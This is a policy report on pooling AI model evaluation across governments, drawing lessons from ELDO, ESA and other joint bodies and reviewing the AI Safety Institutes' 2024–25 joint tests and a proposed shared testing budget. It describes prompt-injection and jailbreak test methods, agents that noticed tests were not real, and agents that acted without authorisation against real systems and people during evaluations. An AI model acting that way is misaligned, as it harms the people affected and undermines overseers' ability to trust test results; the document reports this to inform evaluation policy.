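In 1960 Britain cancelled its Blue Streak missile after spending heavily on it, then offered it to its neighbours as the first stage of a European satellite launcher. Belgium, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands founded ELDO to build the rocket, called Europa. Australia became an associate member because the first launches took place at Woomera. France built the second stage and West Germany the third. Italy worked on the test satellites, and Belgium and the Netherlands on guidance and radio equipment.

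ELDO's members agreed in advance what percentage each would pay. Britain's share was the largest at first, at almost 39 per cent. ELDO had a narrow task, few members and one state that led and paid the most, so it started with much of what the theories recommend.

Science Museum Group's *European Launcher Development Organisation* counts ten launches. The early ones were partial tests, and *European Launcher Development Organisation Overview* counts four launches between November 1968 and November 1971, all failures. The British stage generally worked, but something above it went wrong each time. In June 1970 all three stages fired, but the cover around the satellite didn't come off, and the extra weight kept the satellite from reaching orbit.

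The organisation's design made such failures likely. Each government hired its own companies and managed its own stage. ELDO's central staff couldn't order a French or German contractor to change a design, so nobody was properly in charge of making the parts work together. If the three stages, the guidance system and the satellite's cover each worked four times out of five, the chance of all five working on the same flight would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. A joint programme like this needs someone who can insist on tests of the whole rocket and reject a weak part.

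Britain lost interest as costs rose and it began to doubt that Europe needed its own launcher. Britain and Italy left the rocket project in 1969, and France and West Germany paid 90 per cent of the cost of the next version, according to David Darling's online encyclopaedia. That version flew once, on 5 November 1971, and failed. ELDO planned a third version but never built it, though its first stage became the basis for Ariane, the European rocket that succeeded.

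ELDO merged with a European satellite research organisation to form the European Space Agency (ESA). Ten states signed the ESA convention in 1975. ESA made three changes that are relevant to pooled AI evaluation.

- Members don't have to pay for everything. All of them contribute to the science programme in proportion to national income, and each chooses whether to join other programmes and how much to put in. A state that has no interest in rockets can stay out of them without leaving ESA.
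- One party ran the rocket. France's space agency managed Ariane on ESA's behalf, and France paid more than 60 per cent and promised to cover large overruns. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, in December 1979.
- Members get contracts for their companies roughly in proportion to what they pay. This keeps the private benefit that made states join ELDO, but the programme's managers can place the work.

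The members also made a bargain in 1973 that gave each of the three largest countries its favourite project. France got the rocket, West Germany a laboratory to fly on the American space shuttle, and Britain a maritime communications satellite. The ESA convention also lets members use the agency's own inventions and technical data free of charge for their own purposes (Slovenia's *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske vesoljske agencije*, Tax-Fin-Lex, 2025).

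### Which features the failure shared

Admirers of ZAZIBONA and ECMWF tend to credit their success to the same four features: a narrow task, a small group of founders, joint work that leaves decisions to each country, and costs divided by a fixed rule.

| | Narrow task | Founding group | National decisions kept | Costs divided by a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZAZIBONA | Yes | 4 | Yes | Hosts take turns, with donors' help |
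| ECTEL | Yes | 5 | Mostly | Yes, fees from companies |
| ECMWF | Yes | 13 | Yes | Yes, by national income |
| SESAME | Yes | Under 10 | Yes | Partly, with large voluntary gifts |
| Common Criteria | Yes | 5 | Partly | Yes, developers pay |
| ELDO | Yes | 6, plus Australia | Yes, each ran its own stage | Yes, fixed percentages |

ELDO had all four, so they can't be enough. National control even did damage there, because a rocket is useless unless every part works. ZAZIBONA's work is easy to divide. If Malawi's assessors write a poor report on one generic, the reports on the other products at that session are still useful. Tests of a chatbot in different languages can be divided in the same way, since a weak Telugu test doesn't spoil the Kiswahili one. If a shared test of an AI agent needs common software, secure computers and one developer's permission, it is more like a rocket, and somebody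 has to be in charge of the whole test.

ELDO also needed longer than most of the others to produce something useful. ZAZIBONA considered its first medicines at its first meeting. ELDO's members had to spend most of a decade funding a project that would have no value until its last part worked, and two governments lost patience. SESAME took even longer to open, but it cost far less and had supporters outside the region.

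| | No paralysing rivalry | One member cannot block | One state leads and pays | Secure money and staff | Output each member can use at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZAZIBONA | Yes | Yes | Zimbabwe coordinates, costs are shared | Partly, too few assessors | Yes |
| ECTEL | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, once parliaments act |
| ECMWF | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, every day |
| SESAME | No | Yes | No, but Jordan hosts | Weak until 2012 | Yes, for researchers |
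| Common Criteria | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes, from developers | Yes, up to a limit |
| ELDO | Partly | Any member could hold up its own stage | Britain, until it left | No | None |

These cases give little support to the third condition, that one state leads and pays. None of the five working bodies relies on a single state the way ELDO at first relied on Britain. Britain then left, which is the risk the centre with one rich payer ran in the earlier cost-sharing example. ESA did better with France as leader, so a dominant payer doesn't always make a body fail. The working bodies all have income from fees, a formula or a rota that doesn't need a new political decision each year, though SESAME took until 2012 or later to arrange this.

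The first condition is also too strong. SESAME has worse rivalries than SAARC, but it works because its rules don't let a rivalry stop it. All five working bodies meet the second and fifth conditions, and ELDO meets neither. Six cases chosen because their outcomes were known can't establish much more than that. The animal medicines version of ZAZIBONA is probably the best single piece of evidence about money and staff.

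### Would AI developers apply?

Companies send their medicines to ZAZIBONA because they can't legally sell them without a national licence. The joint review is voluntary and requires the company's written consent, but a company that refuses still faces a separate review in each country. An AI developer that keeps an unreleased model out of a joint test usually faces no such review, so a similar body for AI could have no unreleased models to assess.

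ECTEL has the same advantage as the medicines regulators, because a phone company needs a licence to operate. The Common Criteria have less legal force, and developers pay for certificates largely because governments and other big customers ask for them before they buy. Ministries that buy chatbots could ask for certificates too, without a general AI law. This would only work for products that governments buy in quantity, and a small country would have more influence if its neighbours asked for the same certificate.

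Weather forecasters can measure the air without permission. Testing released AI models is a bit like this, since anyone can pay to use them and check their answers. The analogy with ECMWF therefore fits tests of released models quite well. The analogy with medicines fits tests of unreleased models only where a law or a large buyer makes developers submit them.

Another difference is who produces the evidence. A medicine company runs the trials and hands over the file, and ZAZIBONA's $2,768 pays for assessors to discuss it. AI testers who don't trust the developer's own results have to write the questions, run them and score the answers, so the same budget would cover fewer products. Assessors could review developers' safety reports for less money, but they would then depend on whatever the developer chose to measure.

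Medicines also stay the same. A generic tablet that Botswana registers this year should be the same in three years, and security certificates typically run for two to five years, but a chatbot can change within weeks. If joint AI tests took a median of 12 months to reach a recommendation, the developer would often have replaced the model by then. A joint test would have to finish in weeks, so the members would need to agree beforehand on the questions, the scoring and who does what, whereas ZAZIBONA's regulators could work these out gradually.

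One part of the medicines procedure would transfer easily to AI evaluation. The company signs a consent letter that allows the countries to share its file, and it learns which countries are taking part before it signs. Botswana now also asks for a letter that lets ZAZIBONA pass on its assessment reports. An AI developer could sign a similar standard letter once for a named group of states, which would settle before testing starts which of them share access to a model.

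## The joint AI tests run so far, and who controlled them

Between November 2024 and July 2025, ten governments held three joint exercises to test AI models, without needing a treaty or a new agency. They mainly tested models whose weights anyone can download, which largely avoided the need for developers' permission to test unreleased models. The exercises produced thousands of translated test questions and much practical knowledge, but hardly any results that a ministry could use to choose or regulate a chatbot. Singapore and Britain ran most of the tests, while the others mainly supplied languages, tasks and people to read the answers.

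### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement that governments released at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Six months later, institutes and similar offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco. The United States was the first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

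The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) gives four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It commits the members to very little. Each priority comes with the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the members' work only "may include" joint tests. The statement sets out no budget, staff or voting rule. The ASEAN AI Safety Network began with a similarly loose declaration, but the International Network's founders already had institutes that could test models, and three of them had finished a pilot before the launch.

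In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. NIST, the American institute's parent agency, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it wants the Network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

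### November 2024: three teams, one model

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta publishes. They used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. One contained school maths problems. Another asked about short passages and included questions the passages did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The teams knew both were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but used them because they wanted to compare their testing methods.

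The teams got different scores, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* records.

| Team | Maths, first result (%) | Maths, after corrections (%) | Reading score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first maths score was 6.5 points below the American one. The British and American margins of error were only about half a point, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They had set different limits on how much working the model could write out before answering, and had used different software to pick out its final answer. After they dealt with these differences, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell to 1.6 points. If Singapore had worked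 alone, it might well have published a score six points too low.

The teams couldn't remove the gap in the reading scores by fixing code. The Americans had written detailed instructions for the model and asked it to reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Detailed instructions show how well a model can do, and basic ones are probably closer to what an ordinary user sees. Two institutes can therefore publish scores nine points apart for the same model without either making a mistake. A government that wants to rely on its neighbour's test has to know which approach the neighbour took.

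The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it worked examples only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led a larger exercise, which the members presented in Paris in February 2025. Its main part tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members divided the work.

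The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Members translated the prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, though members translated only part of the set into some languages, including Cantonese. Singapore then ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own testing software. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Finally, members read the answers in the languages they knew. Kenya read those in Kiswahili, and Canada read those in Cantonese and Farsi.

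On average, the human readers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results tended to be slightly worse in other languages than in English, though always within about 10 to 15 points. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Kiswahili the models differed by as much as 31 points, so a Kenyan ministry would have had good reason to prefer the safer one, but the report doesn't identify which model was which.

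It was sometimes hard to tell a safety failure from a language failure. When asked in Telugu about a man in Yokohama, one model drifted into English and wrote that the actress Reese Witherspoon lived in Reykjavik. Differences in local law also caused problems. The Canadian team noticed that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright infringement, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The rules for a joint test therefore have to specify whose law applies.

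An AI judge also scored every answer, and the members compared its scores with the human ones. They differed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six languages: Japanese (18.9 per cent), Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). In a typical disagreement, a model gave a warning and then the harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. For example, when a user wanted to run a DNA test on somebody else's hair, the model explained that the hair needed its root, then suggested talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted this, but the human reader didn't, because the answer would have helped the user go ahead.

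These results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few readers. Still, over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote, which suggests inconsistent readers were not the main cause.

Britain led a second strand, on hacking, which tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a benchmark that France had developed for its own use, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The French benchmark alone took 130,000 attempts, ten for each of its 13,000 prompts. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on the settings beforehand and used Inspect, Britain's testing software, so they could read each other's records without the extra investigation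 that the pilot had needed.

### July 2025: AI agents

In the third exercise, nine members tested AI agents, which can use tools such as a browser or a payment system. They published the results in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver. The United States did not take part, but the hacking tests used code from its institute.

Official accounts differ on who led the exercise. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Britain, Singapore and Japan. But Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, say that Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. Japan translated tasks and checked scores. The report is more reliable because the people who ran the exercise wrote it. The mistake probably comes from confusion with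 the February exercise, which Japan did help lead, as the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) records.

The fraud and leakage strand tested agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. These were the languages on the February list, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay removed. Singapore ran the main tests with simulated tools, so no agent could send real money or emails. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. In a third group, the request was vague or risky, such as emailing a colleague who shared a name with someone else.

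Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools they needed. Other members translated the tasks. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced the Kenyan mobile-money service M-Pesa with Airtel Money. So a small group of Kenyan staff put scams from their own country into a test that ran in nine languages.

Both agents did badly. The larger, closed-weight model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23 per cent. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent. In Kiswahili, the smaller agent refused none of the 29 openly malicious requests for sensitive information. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about today's agents.

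The pass rates also don't separate unsafe behavior from incompetence. An agent failed if it carried out even part of a harmful request, but it also failed if it refused a harmless one or, in some tasks, couldn't work the tools. In Farsi, incompetence sometimes made an agent look safer. The smaller agent was harder to attack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team suspected that this was because it was worse at following Farsi instructions. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

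Some agents also noticed that the tests weren't real. One invented an identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, then advised the user to "use such simulations responsibly and ethically". The refusal rate in such a test may not match how often the agent would refuse a real user.

### How unreliable the AI judges were

The two AI judges in the agent exercise disagreed with the human readers on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The judges were usually more lenient than people, and in one task they classed a user's request that the agent move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the human readers.

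The judges and the human readers disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most kinds of risk. In Kiswahili the judges disagreed with the Kenyan readers on about 40 per cent of tasks, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The Kenyan readers passed only 35 per cent of the agents' attempts, so a judge that failed every attempt would have agreed with them about as often as the real judges did. Part of the explanation may be that the developer of one judge claimed support only for English.

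A joint testing body therefore can't yet save much money by replacing Kiswahili readers with a model of this kind. Better AI judges may have changed this since 2025, but testers would have to check them against human readers in each language to find out.

### The cybersecurity strand

Britain, the European Union's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open-weight models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the AI Office took part. The teams gave each model 119 tasks, ten attempts at each, and a limit on how much text it could process. They then changed one setting at a time.

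Most of the settings made little difference. Doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) produced almost no extra successes. The results became more certain over the first five attempts, but the next five added little certainty. Both findings matter to a small testing office, since five attempts cost half as much as ten. They might not hold for stronger models, which could make better use of a higher limit.

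The choice of benchmark affected success most, and Cybench was much harder than the other benchmark. Faulty test environments also hampered the tests. Keyword searches suggested that the smaller problems, such as missing files, affected 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's.

The report contradicts itself about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In the statistical analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E and don't affect Model F. In the list of key findings and the British summary, the two models are reversed. The advice to try a few settings on each model before a full test applies either way.

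### From joint tests to shared methods

The Network published its three exercises within nine months. Adan and colleagues covered everything published by October 2026 and found no fourth, and none appears to have come out since. Members may still be testing models together in private.

They have published advice instead. In February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they listed what they agreed on. Testers should decide on a test's purpose beforehand, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. The members hadn't agreed on how much information testers should share, or how to test a whole product rather than just the model inside it.

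The first full guide followed in July, when the Network met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for outside testers who use existing tests and have software, often another AI model, score the answers. It covers choosing a benchmark, fixing the settings, getting the best performance out of a model, keeping records and finding bugs. Following this advice would probably have prevented the pilot's mistakes in maths scoring. The guide also calls for checking automated scores against human ones on a representative sample, a step the Kiswahili results show to be essential.

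But it doesn't cover tests of safeguards, tests of agents, advice on writing new tests or the interpretation of results, which made up most of what the members did together in 2025. Kenyan officials checking whether a chatbot refuses Kiswahili requests for help with fraud would need at least three of these four.

Individual members have filled some gaps. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three essays published alongside the guide. France's advice, which suits small states best, is to work out first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with a cheap test and go deeper only if it finds something. Canada argues for openness about methods but would withhold dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons. The members plan to work on agents next.

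As far as the public record shows, the Network now pools methods but no longer pools testing. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the joint tests were also mainly about methods. The members said each time that the results were not the main point, and in 2025 they hid which model had earned which score. They were still learning to test together when they stopped publishing joint tests, and had not yet produced one for a government to act on.

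### Who designed the tests and who ran them

In a November 2026 study of who controlled these exercises, Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers, what counts as harm and how testers score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, funding, data and model access the test runs on. A team has a limited kind of design authority when it adds tasks or languages to a test whose rules someone else wrote, as Kenya did in the agent exercise.

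The researchers recorded the published role of every institute in every exercise. There are 29 records rather than 30 because the United States did not take part in the agent exercise. Seven are blank because the pilot's report names only its three leaders, so the evidence comes from the other 22.

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
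| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Commented on the hacking results | Absent |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led and ran models | Translated and read answers |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran models | Added measures and ran models |
| France | Not recorded | Supplied a benchmark | Supplied tasks and ran models |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Translated and read answers | Designed variations and ran models |
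| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Commented on the hacking results | Ran models |
| Canada | Not recorded | Translated and read answers | Translated and read answers |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Read answers | Wrote tasks, translated and read answers |

Institutes ran models all eight times they led all or part of an exercise. When they took part without leading, they ran models in only 5 of 14 cases. No report records Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so national income can't fully explain which institutes ran models.

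Kenya's role grew from reading Kiswahili answers in February 2025 to writing tasks in July. Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea helped to design the agent exercise without leading it, and Kenya was the only one of the four that ran no tests. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on Moonshot and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues conclude that the exercise gave Kenya no documented means to repeat the test or to decide for itself what counts as a danger to Kenyans.

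They also criticise the weak scoring in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the Network, and Kenya had no control over the judges, so the people best placed to notice errors had little power to fix them.

### Twelve African projects

To see whether the same pattern appears outside the Network, the researchers looked for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources in academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories. They assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects, two of which are Kenya's parts in the joint exercises. Three researchers classified every project separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

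| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of the African team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kiswahili part of the February 2025 exercise | Outside Africa | Outside Africa | None |
| Kenya's part of the agent exercise | Shared | Outside Africa | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google study of medical models | Outside Africa | Outside Africa | Not assessed |
| Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | Outside Africa | Outside Africa | Not assessed |
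| Uhura, a safety test in six languages | African | Outside Africa | Partial |
| AfroBench, 64 languages | African | Outside Africa | Partial |
| IrokoBench, 17 languages | African | Outside Africa | Partial |
| Qhala's critique of a medical benchmark | African | None needed | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review of AI in universities | African | None needed | Of the analysis only |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | African | Partial | Partial |
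| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti, a study of South African tweets | African | African | High |

The ultrasound study shows that computing power is not always the obstacle. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied scans from 120 patients, and ten co-authors from African institutions got credit for collecting images. The analysis was done in Spain, on hardware that an African university could have bought. The hospitals lacked specialist staff and a say in the study's design.

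SAfriSenti is the most encouraging case. With no dedicated funding, South African researchers collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, used their universities' computers and some paid cloud services, and published the results. They relied on volunteers to label the tweets, so the project would be hard to expand.

The main finding is that control over test design alone never gave a team more than partial independence. The teams behind Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench chose what to test and publish, but they depended on free credits from companies such as OpenAI and Google. A company could refuse to renew those credits for a team that had embarrassed it. Adan and colleagues report no case of this among the twelve.

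### How much the study proves

The paper acknowledges that its sources can't show why an institute played a particular role. Canada may have preferred to concentrate on languages, and Kenya may have agreed to do the same. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so a missing record doesn't prove that an institute ran nothing. The twelve projects are the ones with good public documents, not a representative sample. The two sets of evidence also overlap, because two of the three joint exercises are among the African projects.

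They also admit that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. This is a bigger problem than they acknowledge. Under their coding rules, a team that controls its design and publication but uses resources that others can withdraw is "partial" by definition, so a team with design authority alone could not have scored "high". The cases show how common this position is, but they can't show that it leads to worse or more timid tests.

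One of the two "high" scores also depends on a debatable rule. The researchers treat a charity's grant as the team's own resource, but a company's credits as only partly so. The Hewlett Foundation paid for Sunbird AI's processor time. Grants and credits do differ, because a foundation rarely sells the model under test, but Sunbird still needs someone to renew its grant.

The argument about scoring is weaker than the one about who ran the models. Singapore, which had more control than any other participant, contributed the Hindi analysis, so a lack of power can't explain the poor Hindi scores. In the February exercise, disagreement was highest in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages where it exceeded 5 per cent. Differences in the judge models, the tasks and the amount of training data in each language seem at least as likely to be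 responsible.

### What the members gained

Members got things from the joint tests that they could not easily have produced alone. Singapore found and corrected errors in its maths scores because two other teams had run the same test. Kenya got a Kiswahili version of tests that other countries had written or adapted, along with scoring guides and software. Its staff are also co-authors of both 2025 reports. Members also learned from one exercise to the next. After February, they used two judges instead of one and hid the judges' verdicts from the human readers, who might otherwise have copied them.

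The leaders and the other institutes also depended on each other. The agent exercise left 312 records of agents' work to read in each language, 156 for each agent. If a reader needed ten minutes for each, the Kiswahili records alone would take 52 hours, and Singapore needed Kenyans to read them. The leaders had the computers, but they could not have finished the test without people like the four Kenyan staff named in the report. The theory of best-shot goods also suggests that it is efficient to let the best-equipped institute run a test for everyone.

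Kenya may have more freedom than Adan and colleagues suggest. They found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the February test. But Singapore put the prompts and scoring tools in Moonshot's public code repository, and anyone can download both models, so Kenya would need staff and computing power to repeat the test, but not permission. However, developers can now see the prompts too.

Adan and colleagues credit Kenya's institute with some of what it needs, including a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but not with dedicated computing power. Segun and colleagues, however, counted no dedicated AI safety institute in Kenya in 2025. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead the work on at least one kind of harm, including its scoring. Under that arrangement, Kenya could have run its own ten fraud tasks, which would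 have been a small job.

The strongest argument for their view is that the joint tests in Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu stopped after July 2025, when the leaders turned to writing guidance. A member that had supplied only translations and readers could not continue the tests without finding its own models, software and computing power.

### The Network and the five conditions

| Condition | Joint tests, 2024–25 | Best-practice guide, 2026 |
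| --- | --- | --- |
| No paralysing rivalry | Yes | Yes |
| One member cannot block | Yes, members could sit out | Unclear |
| One state leads and pays | Singapore and Britain led and ran the main tests | Britain coordinated |
| Secure money and staff | No common budget, each institute used its own staff | Same |
| Output each member can use at home | Translated tests and methods, but few usable results | Yes, for testing capabilities |

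The second condition has the clearest support. When the United States stayed out of the agent exercise, the other nine members still ran the largest joint test so far, which SAARC's rules would have prevented. The members also had little reason to block anything, since no government had to change a law or accept another government's verdict on a model.

The Network is a weaker test of the first condition because China has never been a member. Its founders were mostly American allies and partners, and they never had to agree with a rival about whose models to test. A Southeast Asian group that wanted to test both American and Chinese chatbots would face that question from the start.

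## What a shared AI testing body would need, and the proposals for one

A shared testing body would need its own engineers and computing power to avoid depending on Singapore and Britain, as the joint tests did. A modest one would cost about $5 million a year, which ten states could afford without much difficulty. Access to the strongest models is much harder to get. In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to keep their new models even from Britain's institute.

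### What governments spend now

Bloomberg describes Britain's AI Security Institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). On 24 October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or about $161 million at the exchange rate in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). The Treasury did not state how many years the money covers. If it covers four, it adds about $40 million a year to the institute's existing budget.

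Canada started much smaller, founding its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. Both governments' totals cover research as well as testing, so they can't be used to work out the price of a single test.

Salaries are the main cost. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that Britain's institute has recruited top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. These people presumably join partly to work on models that nobody outside their developers has seen, which a new shared body could not offer. A new body would save money on software, because Inspect, the British testing software, is free. Several other national institutes already use it.

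Companies also offer governments free use of their models. The Treasury's October package includes a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is not meant to test the companies' models, but a testing body that accepted credits on this scale would have the same problem as the African projects that relied on credits.

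### A worked budget

Suppose a shared body tests twelve models a year in ten languages, and only after their release. In each language, every model gets 400 chatbot requests, some harmful and some harmless, and 100 tasks in which it acts as an agent using simulated tools. The testers run each request and task five times, because further attempts added little certainty in the 2025 hacking tests. That makes 240,000 chatbot answers and 60,000 agent runs a year.

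An AI judge scores everything, and two native speakers each check the same tenth of the results. If they need three minutes for a chatbot answer and ten for an agent run, the checking takes 4,400 hours. Native speakers also prepare 200 new tasks a year in each language, since developers may train on the old ones. At two hours per task, that takes another 4,000 hours.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year ($ thousand) |
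| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers and scientists | 12 people at $180,000, including taxes and pensions | 2,160 |
| Management, legal and security staff | 6 people at $110,000 | 660 |
| Native-speaking readers and writers | 8,400 hours at $30 | 252 |
| Model use | 5 cents per chatbot answer, $5 per agent run | 312 |
| Rented processors for open-weight models | 16 processors all year at $3 an hour | 420 |
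| Office, travel and security audits | Lump sum | 500 |
| Reserve | 15 per cent of the above | 646 |
| Total | | 4,950 |

The unit prices are rough assumptions, and two of them could change the total a lot. If the body had to double its engineers' pay to compete with AI companies, it would need about $7.4 million. If an agent run cost $50 instead of $5, which is possible for long tasks, it would need about $8.1 million. It could control that cost by running fewer long tasks.

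The cost of human readers matters much less. The AI judges of 2025 did so badly in Kiswahili that people would have had to read every answer. If that happened in three of the ten languages, the readers would work almost 12,000 extra hours, but the budget would rise by only $0.4 million. Cutting native speakers would therefore save little, and the body would lose the part of the test it does better than anyone else.

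The budget leaves out the most dangerous tests, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which need secure premises and rare specialists. Hacking tests can also go wrong. In July 2026 Britain's institute and two developers reported that AI agents had acted without authorisation against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). If the best-funded testers can lose control of an agent, a team of twelve should probably start with fraud tasks and simulated tools.

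### Dividing the bill

The table divides $5 million among ten states from Asia, Africa, North America and Oceania. These states are an example and have not agreed to such a plan. The national incomes are rounded figures for total economic output in 2025.

| State | National income ($ billion) | Equal share ($ thousand) | Share by income ($ thousand) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | 2,300 | 500 | 1,368 |
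| South Korea | 1,850 | 500 | 1,101 |
| Australia | 1,800 | 500 | 1,071 |
| Singapore | 570 | 500 | 339 |
| Philippines | 490 | 500 | 291 |
| Vietnam | 480 | 500 | 286 |
| Malaysia | 470 | 500 | 280 |
| Nigeria | 290 | 500 | 173 |
| Kenya | 140 | 500 | 83 |
| Rwanda | 15 | 500 | 9 |

Seven of the ten would pay less under the income formula, so they would win a simple vote on it. The three richest would then pay 71 per cent of the budget and would want some protection against being outvoted by the other seven, such as the European weather centre's rule that a majority must also provide most of the money.

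The income formula makes the body depend on its largest payers. If Canada left, everyone else's bill would rise by 38 per cent, and Kenya's would go from $83,000 to about $115,000. Capping any state's share at 20 per cent would reduce this dependence, but Kenya would then pay about $114,000 from the start, roughly what it would pay if Canada left the uncapped body. A two-year notice period for leaving looks like better value, since it costs nothing while everybody stays.

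Even the largest of these sums is small for the government that would pay it. Canada's share is about a fifth of the annual funding it promised its own institute. The harder question for a finance ministry is whether the body would be allowed to test anything important.

### Claude Mythos and who decides on access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. It did so because of cybersecurity concerns, and the US National Security Agency was already using the model, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI*. Britain's institute also got access. Its evaluation showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

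Other governments then turned to Britain. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work. Most of them could not have tested the model at any price, because Anthropic decided who could use it. At that point, relying on one strong institute looked sensible, because one careful test by Britain had given many governments a warning they could not have produced.

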